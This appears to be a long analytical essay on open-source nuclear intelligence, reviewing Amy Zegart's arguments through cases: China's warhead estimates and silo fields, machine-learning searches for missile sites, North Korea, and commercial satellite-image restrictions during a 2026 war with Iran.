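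The study still led to a congressional hearing and circulated among senior Pentagon officials, including the Air Force's vice chief of staff, according to the *Washington Post*. One defense official said people were checking it against classified information. John Bolton, a former under secretary of state for arms control, praised the students on Fox News and said intelligence agencies should look at their insights, according to Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels*. Mark Stokes, who ran a think tank on Asian security, was more measured in *China's Nuke Arsenal May Be Bigger Than We Thought* (2011), saying the work highlighted how uncertain everyone was about China's arsenal and that the question was worth asking.

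Zegart thinks the study sent officials on a fruitless search. It certainly took some of their time, but it does not seem to have changed their minds for long, because in 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's warheads numbered in the low 200s.

### China's arsenal since 2011

China has since built many more weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads, roughly three times the Pentagon's figure for 2020. That is only a fifth of what Karber's students thought China might have had in 2011. The growth doesn't vindicate their method either, because they extrapolated from a 1960s forecast that contained no information about a buildup decades later.

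Karber's critics also turned out to be wrong about some things. Kristensen wrote in 2011 that no vast expansion was in sight. Lewis calculated that China had enough plutonium for probably no more than 375 warheads, with an extreme upper limit of 700. China is now estimated to have well over 375 warheads, although the Pentagon says it has not made large quantities of plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s. Independent experts now estimate that China has about 2.9 metric tons of plutonium, compared with the 1.8 tons Kristensen used. Lewis's calculation was good enough to rule out 3,000 warheads, but his probable maximum was too low.

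The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but forecasts remain contentious. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of assessing this growth. It quotes Anthony Cotton, then the general in charge of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. That is true of some recent estimates at most. Two older Defense Intelligence Agency projections, cited by Kristensen and colleagues, were much too high. The agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020.

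### A machine search for missile sites

Zegart's main example of machine learning also comes from China. In 2017 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes images for the US government, asked researchers at the University of Missouri how well software could find surface-to-air missile sites. These sites defend against aircraft and do not hold China's long-range nuclear missiles, but they are a good test because they are rare and scattered over a large area.

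Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) used a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*. During training, the program estimates whether a picture shows a missile site, and software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network responds to patterns that distinguish missile sites from other places, even though nobody has given it a definition of a launch pad.

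Networks usually need a huge number of examples, and the researchers had only 94 Chinese sites outside the area they wanted to search. They shifted, mirrored and rotated the pictures of these sites to make nearly 900,000 training images. For counterexamples, they used places five kilometers north, south, east and west of each site, where the landscape was likely to be similar. They also started with a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, so it did not have to learn basic visual features from scratch.

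The network then examined about 88,600 square kilometers of southeastern China, divided into 19.7 million overlapping squares. It flagged about 9,300 squares, which another program grouped into 2,079 candidate sites for people to check. The researchers compared this search with one done by eye.

| | Search by eye | Search with the network |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three students with about 700 hours' experience of satellite images | Four novices with no experience |
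| What they looked at | The whole area | 2,079 candidate sites |
| Average time per person | About 60 hours | About 42 minutes |
| Computer processing | None | About 13 hours |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 90 percent | About 90 percent |

Zegart writes that the computer finished the job in 42 minutes, but that was the time people spent checking its suggestions. The researchers also counted only human labor when they claimed the search was 81 times faster. With the 13 hours of processing included, it was about four times faster. The labor saved is still valuable, because an analyst can do other work while a computer runs.

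She also writes that the computer and the human team each identified 90 percent of the sites, but that figure is an F1 score, which combines missed sites and false alarms in one number. The three students searching by eye found 15, 12 and 14 of the 16 known sites, or 85 percent on average. All three found the two sites among the 16 that were new to the researchers.

The area had only 16 known sites, so more than 99 percent of the network's candidates were false alarms. The network greatly narrowed the search, but people still had to decide what was at each location.

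Mobile launchers are harder to find than missile sites. A typical site has four to six launch pads around a command post, often linked by a road, and this layout remains when the missiles leave. The network probably relied on the layout, since its accuracy hardly fell when the researchers removed color from the images. A launcher is a truck that can move to another site or park inside a building. The researchers could not even tell reliably from one image whether a site was active.

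This method would also be harder to apply to nuclear sites, because there are probably fewer than 94 known examples of secret enrichment plants, and these plants may not share a layout as recognizable as a ring of launch pads.

Later research has tried other ways to recognize missile sites. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, used neural networks to detect the parts of a site separately and then combined the results. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *MilChat*, trained a small language model to interpret images and produce written explanations of its answers. In their test, it recognized over 80 percent of the military images, and 98 percent of the images it labeled military really were.

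Those results are less impressive for an actual search. About two thirds of the test images showed military sites, but almost all of a real landscape contains none. A program that wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary images would raise 30,000 false alarms per million. Köksal and Alatan also took their civilian images from in and around cities, while many missile sites are remote, so their model may partly have learned to distinguish urban from rural areas. The Missouri researchers avoided this problem by taking counterexamples from near the missile sites.

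International inspectors already use machine learning for narrower tasks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban uses it to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions, and the IAEA is applying it to remote monitoring.

### The silo fields

In 2021 researchers made a much larger discovery in China by looking through commercial images themselves. In June, Lewis and his colleague Decker Eveleth reported that China was building about 120 silos, underground launch tubes for long-range missiles, in the desert near Yumen. Construction crews had covered silos with large domes that hid the work underneath but were easy to recognize from above. The domes stood in a regular grid, about three kilometers apart.

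In July Korda and Kristensen reported a second field near Hami, with the same kind of domes. In August Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third near Ordos. Lee's institute belongs to the US Air Force, so not all the discoveries came from outside government. Kristensen and colleagues now count 320 silos: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 in the third field, which they call Yulin.

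US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, confirmed the finding after the second report. It wrote on Twitter that this was the second time in two months the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

Zegart's 2023 chapter does not mention the silos, but they support her argument in two ways. First, the researchers gave the public pictures and locations that anyone could check, which was useful even if the government already knew about the silos, because official warnings about China's buildup had been general. Second, Strategic Command's reply implied that the government did already know, which is one of the risks she lists. As of 2026, the Chinese government has barely acknowledged the three fields, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

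Karber's students inferred the number of weapons inside the tunnels directly from the tunnels' length. The silo researchers had stronger evidence and claimed less. They could count the construction sites, and other analysts could buy images of the same places and watch the work continue. Those counts did not establish the number of warheads, because a silo may be empty and a missile can carry more than one warhead. Kristensen and colleagues still treat the number of loaded silos as uncertain, although the Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100.

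### Who checks the work

Zegart worries that nobody holds outside analysts to account. Review is voluntary, nobody assigns them priorities, and even the best groups set their own standards.

All of this applied both to Karber's students and to the researchers outside government who found the silos, so it cannot explain why only the second group was right. A required review would probably have caught the 3,000 figure, since the plutonium calculation is short and the estimates it needs were public, but it would also have delayed the silo reports. The silo researchers benefited from choosing their own subjects because they did not have to wait for an agency to decide that the public should see the fields.

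The Karber case also fits poorly with Zegart's fear that errors go viral online before anyone can correct them, because experts disputed the number before the *Washington Post* published its story. On October 27, Acton (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation to the "Underground Great Wall"*, disputed a *Wall Street Journal* story about 3,000 warheads and noted that Lewis had traced the origin of such reports in 2004. The *Post* story appeared on November 29. Kulacki had talked at length with its reporter beforehand, according to Lewis, and the newspaper then declined to print letters from either Kulacki or Lewis. The experts published their corrections on blogs. The false number began on the internet, but it reached Congress through newspapers with professional editors.

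Errors posted online can be corrected quickly. In 2013 someone claiming to be a former CIA analyst suggested in a post on *Wired*'s website that China had a secret complex. A blogger who specialized in maps and satellite images showed that the site was an industrial park.

In the same volume as Zegart's chapter, Vipin Narang and Heather Williams are more hopeful about open platforms, where experts can answer a false or alarming claim in front of the people who read it. Their example in *Thermonuclear Twitter?* is from 2022, when Vladimir Putin ordered a higher level of nuclear alert during the war in Ukraine. The news spread on Twitter and caused widespread anxiety. Nuclear experts calmed people by explaining, also on Twitter, that the order was largely rhetorical and had no practical effect on Russia's forces. But Narang and Williams conclude that platforms differ in the amount, speed and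 accuracy of the information they carry, and that some are dangerous channels for disinformation.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. Kristensen feared in 2011 that readers would forget the details of the Karber story and remember the headlines. Experts had publicly answered the claim by then, but a congressional staffer who had read only the newspaper might not have known.

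Zegart expects intelligence agencies, as verifiers of last resort, to do more and more of this checking. In both Chinese cases, they had information that outsiders lacked. Officials compared Karber's claim with classified estimates, and Strategic Command could confirm the silos. But officials sometimes make claims without providing evidence, and then outsiders have to check the government.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The test-ban organization confirmed that its instruments had detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day, but they were too weak for it to determine the cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic monitoring center, said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. Commercial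 images show drilling equipment and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, which could be preparations for testing but do not prove that China tested in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues report that American officials have offered no further evidence, so it is still unclear whether China conducted a test that day.

Outside and official estimates can also depend on each other. Kristensen and colleagues can get from the missiles, submarines and aircraft they observe to more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to the new silos. Their figure of 620 therefore includes many warheads for missiles that China is still putting into service. They acknowledge this and warn that governments and researchers can build on each other's estimates without readers noticing. Their agreement with the Pentagon is thus weaker confirmation than two fully independent counts would be.

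### Training and codes of practice

Zegart wants the leading groups of outside analysts to write down and formalize their existing good practices and contacts with officials. She does not propose licensing analysts. She expects more people to enter the field, from more countries and with less expertise and fewer ties to American and allied governments. Informal trust among a few groups will then be less useful.

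Some of this work had begun before her chapter appeared. In July 2019 the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a policy organization in Iowa, began a series of international workshops meant to examine ethical problems in open-source analysis and produce recommendations. Ethics matters here because even an accurate finding may be one that an analyst shouldn't publish. One workshop covered ethical decisions in satellite image analysis, and the Open Nuclear Network, a group that uses open sources to reduce nuclear risks, helped sponsor it.

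The Federation of American Scientists helps fill the gap in formal training by running boot camps for new open-source analysts. It held camps in 2025 and 2026, one of which brought together more than two dozen people from around the world.

Training could have prevented much of what went wrong at Georgetown. A student who had learned to find the original source of a number would have been suspicious of the blog posts, and one who knew how much plutonium a warhead needs could have checked the total in a few minutes. Training is less likely to stop someone who wants publicity or has a political aim, because the workshops and boot camps are voluntary. Zegart also points out that better methods help everyone who learns them, including adversaries.

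## North Korea and the 2026 Iran war: harm from accurate findings and control of the images

### What outsiders found in North Korea

North Korea announced its first two nuclear tests, in 2006 and 2009, without revealing exactly where it held them. In 2012 Siegfried Hecker and Frank Pabian worked out the locations of both explosions and the tunnels used for them from commercial satellite images and public seismic records. Seismic stations record when an explosion's shock waves arrive, and comparing the times at several stations gives an approximate position. Images of tunnel entrances and roads can then narrow down the location.

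Zegart writes that Pabian and Hecker's locations proved highly accurate when North Korea revealed the real ones six years later. Pabian was the lead author of the 2018 article she cites for this, so he was partly assessing his own work. But anyone could compare the locations North Korea revealed with those he and Hecker had already published, which is a clearer test than most findings by outside analysts have had.

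Hecker also knew things he could not have learned from satellite images. In November 2010 North Korea showed him and his Stanford colleagues a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. Zegart knows of no foreigners who have entered those facilities since. The group combined what they had seen with later satellite images, and used a 3D modeling program to reconstruct the plant and follow work on a new reactor nearby. They concluded that the reactor was far from operating and that North Korea must also have an undisclosed pilot centrifuge plant. Although anyone could have used the images and software, the group also relied on a visit that was not open to everyone, so their work is a poor example of what an ordinary person with an internet connection can do.

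The crowdsourcing project Geo4Nonpro is a better example. Zegart credits it with locating Kangson, a secret North Korean uranium enrichment plant. That is a narrower achievement than discovering that the plant existed, a distinction that also matters at Natanz. Knowing where a building is also does not establish what happens inside it.

Outside analysts have also caught North Korea exaggerating. In 2016, Jeffrey Lewis's team helped prove that a submarine-launched missile had failed and that Kim Jong Un's claim of success relied on a doctored video.

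### Evidence that officials can share

American officials who want to show a spy satellite image to inspectors or a foreign government must first get it declassified, which takes time and may reveal what the satellite can do. A commercial image avoids both problems. Zegart adds that secrecy weakens analysis, because the more highly classified something is, the fewer people can examine it, and nuclear intelligence is often very highly classified.

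Zegart cites a partnership announced in May 2018 as evidence that officials value public findings. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency agreed to produce unclassified reports about North Korea. The agency probably would not have agreed if it saw no use for public analysis. But Zegart describes no case in which a finding about North Korea persuaded an ally or changed a negotiation. Natanz, where publication made Iran answer questions, is still better evidence of this benefit.

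### Announcing what the agencies already know

In January 2019 CSIS announced that it had found an undeclared missile base at Sino-ri in North Korea and estimated that there might be 19 more. Zegart uses this as her example of repetition. She writes that American intelligence agencies already knew about many undeclared sites, but the story made national news, and officials had to explain to the rest of the government what they already knew.

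The evidence for this harm is thin. It comes from interviews, and the former official Zegart quotes was "sure" that the agencies had to do a lot of explaining, which sounds like an inference from someone who no longer worked there. One of the news stories she cites, from the *New York Times*, appeared in November 2018, two months before the Sino-ri report, so it cannot have been a reaction to that report.

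CSIS was also an odd choice of example, because it had become a partner of an intelligence agency eight months earlier. Zegart mentions the partnership elsewhere in the chapter but does not say whether the Sino-ri report came out of it. If it did, the government helped produce the publicity that she says distracted it. Otherwise, CSIS could at least have asked the agency how much of the report was new.

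A report can also be new to the public even when an intelligence agency already knows what it contains. North Korea had not declared the base, and the public had no access to the classified files. Officials did lose time explaining Sino-ri, but some of that time went to informing members of Congress, which is part of an intelligence agency's job. The word "discovery" caused much of the trouble. CSIS could have published the same images and said that the government probably knew about the site.

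### Teaching a government to hide

Countermeasures are a more serious problem because they can deprive both outsiders and intelligence agencies of a source. Zegart gives the example of a North Korean reactor of a type that makes plutonium for bombs while it runs. Analysts could use its hot-water cooling line to tell whether it was running, because a working reactor has to get rid of heat. After Western news reports described this clue, North Korea concealed the line.

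Zegart writes that the reports led to the concealment, relying on two earlier accounts, one by Pabian and one co-written by Allison Puccioni. The sequence fits her explanation, and there are few other obvious reasons to hide a water pipe. But a satellite image can show that a pipe has disappeared, not why, and North Korea might have hidden it even without the reports.

Her other North Korean example is more familiar but weaker. In 2016 North Korea released photographs of a round nuclear device that analysts nicknamed the "disco ball". David Schmerler used objects in the room to measure the device and identify the building. An object of known size gives the scale for anything at the same distance from the camera. North Korea showed its next warhead in a bare white room, with no objects to measure it against. Zegart concedes that nobody can know whether Schmerler's work caused the change. A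 propaganda office might have preferred a plain background.

She also reports that Google Earth prompted China to hide military facilities from more frequent satellite passes. But the domes over China's missile silos, which concealed the digging, made the silo fields easier to recognize.

The damage from a countermeasure depends on what else the intelligence agencies can see. If they had relied on the cooling line too, publication deprived them of a useful sign of plutonium production. If they had other sources, outsiders lost more than they did. Zegart also raises a possible benefit, that the need to hide from so many observers might slow nuclear programs by adding to their costs, but she leaves the question open. The answer probably depends on what a government has to hide, since a white room costs almost nothing while digging a reactor into a mountain is expensive.

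### Useful fictions in a crisis

The remaining risk Zegart describes is that an accurate finding could make a crisis worse. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the CIA armed the Afghan fighters resisting it. The Soviets knew this, and the Americans knew they knew. But because the Americans did not admit it, the Soviets could avoid a direct confrontation with another nuclear power. The pretence also made it harder for the Soviets to retaliate against Pakistan and Egypt, which were helping the Americans.

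The example shows why governments keep up such fictions, and that a fiction can last even when everyone involved knows the truth. But no outside analyst endangered this one. Exposure becomes dangerous when it puts a leader under public pressure to respond, and Zegart gives no case in which an open-source finding has done that.

Zegart gives a hypothetical example of how an accurate finding could cause harm. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that got Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Congressional elections were days away, and he was under intense pressure to look tough. Zegart argues that if nuclear sleuths had exposed the agreement at the time, it might have collapsed and the crisis might have escalated.

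That fear is reasonable about a leak, but less so about satellite images. Kennedy's brother Robert made the promise privately to the Soviet ambassador, and the missiles stayed in Turkey until the following year, so there was nothing to photograph during the crisis. A modern sleuth might have found a careless message or a flight record, but a leak from an official would have been much more likely. Open-source analysis is more of a threat to fictions that require people to ignore something visible, such as a convoy, a damaged building or a missile site.

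### How companies restricted images of the 2026 war

People might try to hold back accurate images that could do harm, as American satellite companies did during the American and Israeli war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

In the war's first days, commercial images repeatedly gave the public information before the Pentagon did. On March 2 CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Journalists also investigated a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 175 people. They used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk. President Trump denied American involvement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that open source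 was "not the place" to determine what had happened. News organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

Many of these pictures came from Planet Labs, which had more than 200 satellites by then and could photograph most of the world's land daily. Its customers normally received new images almost immediately. The company then restricted access to the images in steps.

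| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Delayed new images by 96 hours | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| March 10 | Extended the delay to 14 days | The same area and all of Iran |
| April 4 | Withheld images taken since March 9 indefinitely, with exceptions case by case | Iran and the wider conflict zone |

Planet's explanation for the limits changed. When it announced the 96-hour delay, it did not say whether the US government had asked for it, according to Al-Monitor's *leading satellite firm hold back gulf state images* (2026). Planet later extended the delay, as Arana (2026) reported for AFP in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, and then said that no government had ordered the limits. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the region. Planet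 expected the policy to last until the war ended, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

Planet's main competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor applied its own controls, which can limit who may order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or where adversaries are attacking.

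### Was there a good security reason?

Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. The concern had a precedent. Iran had used commercial images to watch American forces in Iraq before its 2020 missile attack, as Zegart told Congress in 2023. But CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American satellite company in the new war.

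Sam Lair is a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Lewis's team did its work on Matiran. He accepted the case for a delay but not for an indefinite ban. Lair told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem", and guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

Withholding images for two weeks is enough to protect ships, aircraft and troops that move. It does less to protect fixed targets such as a radar or a hangar, but Iran could have found those in older images anyway. The stronger argument for a longer ban is that an attacker can use images taken after an attack to see what it missed and may need to hit again, and those images can remain useful for more than two weeks.

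Iran had other ways to find out, however. It published satellite images of its own that documented more than a hundred successful strikes. News organizations reported that it was also getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images. One was MizarVision, whose name a forger had used. So the American limits probably kept little from Iran, except perhaps some of the sharpest and most frequent images.

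Lair's guess about embarrassment is harder to test, because the restrictions followed both embarrassing reports and Iranian attacks on American bases, and either could have prompted them. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, which is hard to explain as protection for American bases.

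### Working without the usual pictures

Journalists objected mainly to the delay. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent evidence matters most in the first one to three days after a strike, while governments are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of the open-source investigative group Bellingcat told GIJN that the group would have to qualify its findings more carefully until it could get images. Humanitarian groups may also need current images to decide where to send help.

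Researchers found substitutes. Some bought images from Airbus in France, which charges a few hundred dollars an image, or from companies and resellers in South Korea, Germany and Australia. Others used Copernicus, the European Union's satellite program. Bellingcat used radar data from a Copernicus satellite to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

The *Washington Post* used Iran's own images to count damage at American bases. An image released by one side in a war could easily be false, so the reporters laid the Iranian images over the last sharp ones they had from Planet and blurrier ones from Copernicus, and found that they matched. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. They also used older Planet images to find ten damaged structures that Iran's images had not shown.

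This was good work, but it depended on images from before the cutoff. As a ban goes on, the trustworthy images available for comparison get older, and a forger can more easily explain away differences between them and a fake. The restrictions were meant to keep pictures away from Iran, but strangely, they also left American reporters relying on Iranian ones.

The substitutes are less useful for studying a nuclear site. The sharpest pictures from Copernicus's ordinary cameras have pixels ten meters across. They can show a burned building or a large excavation, but not the vents, pipes and storage cylinders that analysts look for at an enrichment plant. Airbus sells much sharper images, but buyers have to know which place and day to request.

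### Iran's nuclear sites

In early March, Vantor said its images showed rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile facilities. One of its executives argued that wide access to images makes it harder to hide what is happening. Within days, its occasional releases of pictures from the Gulf had stopped.

By early July Planet was restoring access to its Middle East images, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that the company released about 250,000 pictures taken from March 9 onward. BBC journalists used them to examine the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr, which both have nuclear facilities. Most of the damage they described was to ordinary military targets, such as hangars, shipyards and ammunition stores.

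CNN reported signs of repair at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel site close to Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. It saw no repairs at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. Important parts of those sites are underground, so the lack of visible work does not prove that Iran left them alone.

Nuclear analysts can usually wait two weeks for an image, because building or repairing an enrichment plant takes months. But in a gap of almost four months, Iran could have dug a tunnel entrance and covered it again before outsiders saw the first image. The restored archive lets analysts find such work afterward, much as David Albright and Corey Hinderstein used an archived image to study the halls at Natanz, but any warning would come late.

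An archive also contains only the pictures satellites took. Planet's fleet kept photographing the region routinely, but the sharpest images often exist because a customer ordered them. If controls like Vantor's stop an analyst from ordering a picture of a nuclear site on a particular day, lifting them later cannot recover that picture.

### Who controls the images

The US government has had legal power over these companies from the start. Since 1992 every American operator has needed a federal license, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. This power is known as shutter control, and CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Because an order would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it would be difficult to challenge as a violation of press freedom. Zegart noted in 2023 that American law also restricted how sharp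 commercial images could be, which places they could show and which foreigners could buy them.

The US government has found easier ways to restrict commercial satellite images than a formal order. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2026, the government asked companies to restrict their images. Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a *New York Times* opinion video, argue that such requests carry great weight because the government is the companies' biggest customer.

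A request may also avoid the limits on a formal order. Under a 2020 rule change, restrictions were meant to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Planet's April restriction covered a whole region and had no end date.

As of late November 2026, Planet had only partly restored access to Middle East images, according to Militarnyi. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs fear that such a plan would give officials more control over what the companies sell to everyone else.

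All this weakens the claim that technology has democratized intelligence, but does not refute it. Reporters still documented damage that the government had not acknowledged, so the old monopoly did not return. But they had European satellite images, a foreign government's pictures and the budgets of large newsrooms, while a hobbyist who depended on one American company could do much less. More people can analyze images than during the Cold War, but a few companies and the governments that license them still decide which recent, sharp images those people can see.

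The American government's control has limits too. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped offering pictures of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered their own. In her 2023 chapter, Zegart wrote that an informal community led by Americans served the country's interests well. Restrictions that send customers to foreign companies could undermine that benefit, because they would speed up the shift she expects toward analysts with weaker ties to Washington.

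Some researchers want a satellite free from government pressure. Bill Greer, a former employee of the company now called Vantor, co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit that plans to launch one for journalists and humanitarian groups. Common Space still has to raise the money, find a country outside American control to license the satellite, and work out how to keep the images from anyone who would use them to choose targets.
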